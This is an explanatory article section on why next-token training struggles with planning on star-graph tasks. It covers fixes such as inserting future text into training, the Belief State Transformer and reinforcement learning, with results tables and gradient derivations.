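### Putting the future into the training text

Thankaraj and colleagues keep ordinary next-token prediction but change the training text. In half of the examples, they copy a piece of the later text to an earlier point and put markers around it. In the star, this might produce 50, [46], 3, 71, 46, 22, where the brackets are the markers. The model has to predict 46 directly after 50, when it can't yet copy it from the edge that starts at 71. To predict the 3 that follows, it only has to trace back two edges from 46, instead of three from 22.

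When generating, the model can write a marked piece of the future first or go straight to the answer. With Llama 3.2 1B, the results were:

| Star | Normal training | Future inserted, model answers directly | Future inserted, model writes a subgoal first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five arms of 5 nodes | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Twenty arms of 5 nodes | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Two arms of 10 nodes | 50% | 50% | 91% |

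These figures are for the version that copied pieces of varying length from random places on the path. On the shorter arms, the model no longer needed a written subgoal, so it had learned from the inserted text to find the right arm internally. Writing a subgoal helped a lot on the longer arms, probably because it split the search into two shorter ones.

The benefit was smaller in a more complicated task, where the model had to write out the steps of an algorithm that finds groups of mutually reachable nodes. For networks of 15 nodes, accuracy rose from 27% to 48% when the model answered directly, and to 51% when it wrote a future step first.

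Thankaraj and colleagues also trained models on children's stories. GPT-4 preferred their model's stories to those of a normally trained model 77% of the time when their model was given a sentence to work towards, but only 40% of the time when it wasn't. Inserting future text thus made it easier to direct a story towards a chosen event, but there is no sign that the model planned better without being given such a sentence.

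### Reading from both ends

The Belief State Transformer of Hu and colleagues changes the objective and the architecture. One network reads the text before a gap, and another reads the text after it, from right to left. Together, they predict the first and last tokens in the gap. Training uses every possible gap in each text.

In the star, if the second network reads 22, the model has to predict the 46 before it. If the second network reads 46 and 22, the model has to predict 71, and so on back to 3. Each step requires looking up only one edge. The second network never receives the edge list, so the first has to pass on which node comes before which. The same information makes it easy to choose 3. To generate a path, the model uses the first network and leaves the text after the gap empty.

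This model learned all three stars that Hu and colleagues tried, including one with two arms of 20 nodes. When they removed either the second network or the prediction of the last missing token, the model went back to guessing.

They also prove that the first network's output must be a belief state if the model predicts perfectly. The proof applies the chain rule from right to left. For a context $c$ followed by three tokens,

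$$P(x_1,x_2,x_3\mid c)=P(x_3\mid c)\,P(x_2\mid c,x_3)\,P(x_1\mid c,x_2,x_3).$$

The model can calculate each factor from its vector for $c$ and from the tokens after $c$. That vector therefore determines the probability of every possible continuation.

Ordinary multi-token prediction offers no such guarantee, because it predicts each future token separately. Suppose the next two bits always match after one context and always differ after another, and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases. A model could then give the correct probabilities for each bit without distinguishing the two contexts.

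The number of gaps grows with the square of the text's length, so training takes more compute. Hu and colleagues tested the method only on small problems and leave open how well it performs at larger scale.

### Why ordinary text may be easier

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that next-token training on stories can fail to teach planning, as it does on the star graph. In their example, Bob turns against his friend Alex, who is fighting an evil king. Bob tries to stop Alex but fails, and later reveals that he is a double agent who failed on purpose. The writer had to have this explanation in mind when writing the betrayal. But a model in training reads the betrayal before it has to predict the explanation, so it may learn to explain past events without learning to prepare for future ones. Such a model would write arbitrary twists and then invent reasons for them. Bachmann and Nagarajan say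 it is unclear whether ordinary text generation suffers from the same failure.

Next-token training probably has less trouble with ordinary text. In the star, only one choice is uncertain once the model is given the true earlier nodes. Most words in a story are uncertain even when the model has read everything before them, so an idea of where the story is going can still improve many predictions. Huang and colleagues tested a similar difference with trees in which every node on the path before the goal has two branches, so the model can't complete the path just by copying. On these trees, next-token training improved with more data and larger models, although multi-token prediction was still better in most cases.

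Ordinary text also contains plans of many lengths, whereas every plan in the original star task has the same length. A writer may put "an" directly before "accountant" or several words before it, as in "an unusually careful accountant". If Frydenlund's explanation is right, a model could learn the first steps of a method from the short cases and later extend it.

Partial knowledge also helps in the accountant example. A model with only a vague idea of the profession might give "an" a probability of 0.5. Its average loss would be 0.69, much closer to the best possible 0.61 than to the 1.19 of a model that relied on word frequency. But in the star, knowing two of the three backward steps doesn't improve the guess at all.

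Writers also often announce their plans, for example by stating the conclusion in a title, an abstract or an opening sentence before the argument begins. These statements are much like the passages that Thankaraj and colleagues insert.

None of these arguments measures how much signal real text provides, and they are weakest for distant plans such as plot twists, which affect few words. Frydenlund expects the failure to be much milder in complex tasks, if it occurs there at all, but he tested only graphs. Qwen3's weak backward planning in couplets might be a sign of lost training signal, or it might only mean that the model loses little by looking up a rhyme late.

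The problem also occurs outside star graphs, but its size varies greatly from task to task. Huang and colleagues compared next-token prediction with predicting seven tokens at once. Predicting seven raised accuracy only from 60% to 65% on Countdown, a puzzle where the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, but from 10% to 87% on a logic puzzle where it has to satisfy several conditions at once. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that even three-digit addition took less data to learn when the model didn't receive the true earlier digits of the answer.

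### Rewarding a model for where its own words lead

In pretraining, a model that assigns more probability to the wrong arm is still given the correct node as its next input. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue along the arm it chose, and the reward can depend on where the path ends. Training then raises the probability of choices that led to higher rewards, which could encourage planning in a way that pretraining does not.

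Suppose a model begins the second line of a couplet in one of two ways, each half the time. It completes the rhyme 90% of the time after the first beginning and 50% of the time after the second. If human writers use both beginnings equally often, pretraining leaves their probabilities at one half. Training with a reward of 1 for each rhyme would make the first more likely, because its average reward of 0.9 is above the overall average of 0.7.

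Representing possible endings before starting a line would help the model choose well in many different poems. But the model might also earn the reward by always choosing simple words that are easy to rhyme, without planning any particular ending. It is therefore a conjecture that reinforcement learning strengthens latent planning in language models. The clearest support comes from much simpler settings, such as the card game studied by Douglas and colleagues, where a model retrained on its own winning games learns to play the opening that always wins.

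The star shows that rewards don't solve every problem with planning. Let $p$ be the probability that a model chooses the right arm, and assume that it then follows the arm without errors. If a correct path earns a reward of 1 and any other path earns 0, the expected reward is $p$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \ln p.$$

Next-token training already follows the gradient of $\ln p$ at this choice, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct arm. When the model guesses among five arms, $p$ is one fifth, so the gradient of the expected reward points in the same direction but is only a fifth as large. The reward therefore adds no information about how to trace an arm backwards.

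Letting the model write something before it answers could help. A model that sometimes wrote 22, 46, 71, 3 would find the right arm by looking up one edge at a time, and the reward would make it do so more often. But the model has to try this occasionally before a reward can reinforce it. When Frydenlund trained models to list the nodes of the arm in any order before answering, the models did not learn to use the easy backward order. Those models learned from examples, not rewards, but the result suggests that a useful order won't necessarily appear by itself. A pretrained language model may have an advantage, because its training text probably includes people working backwards from a goal.

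Training on a model's own outputs could also reduce compounding errors. Ordinary text seldom shows how to continue after the particular mistakes a model makes, but the model's own attempts contain those mistakes. If some attempts recover and earn a reward, training can reinforce the recovery. To test whether the model also learns to avoid the mistakes by planning ahead, researchers could train copies of one base model with and without such rewards, then repeat the interventions on planned words in both.
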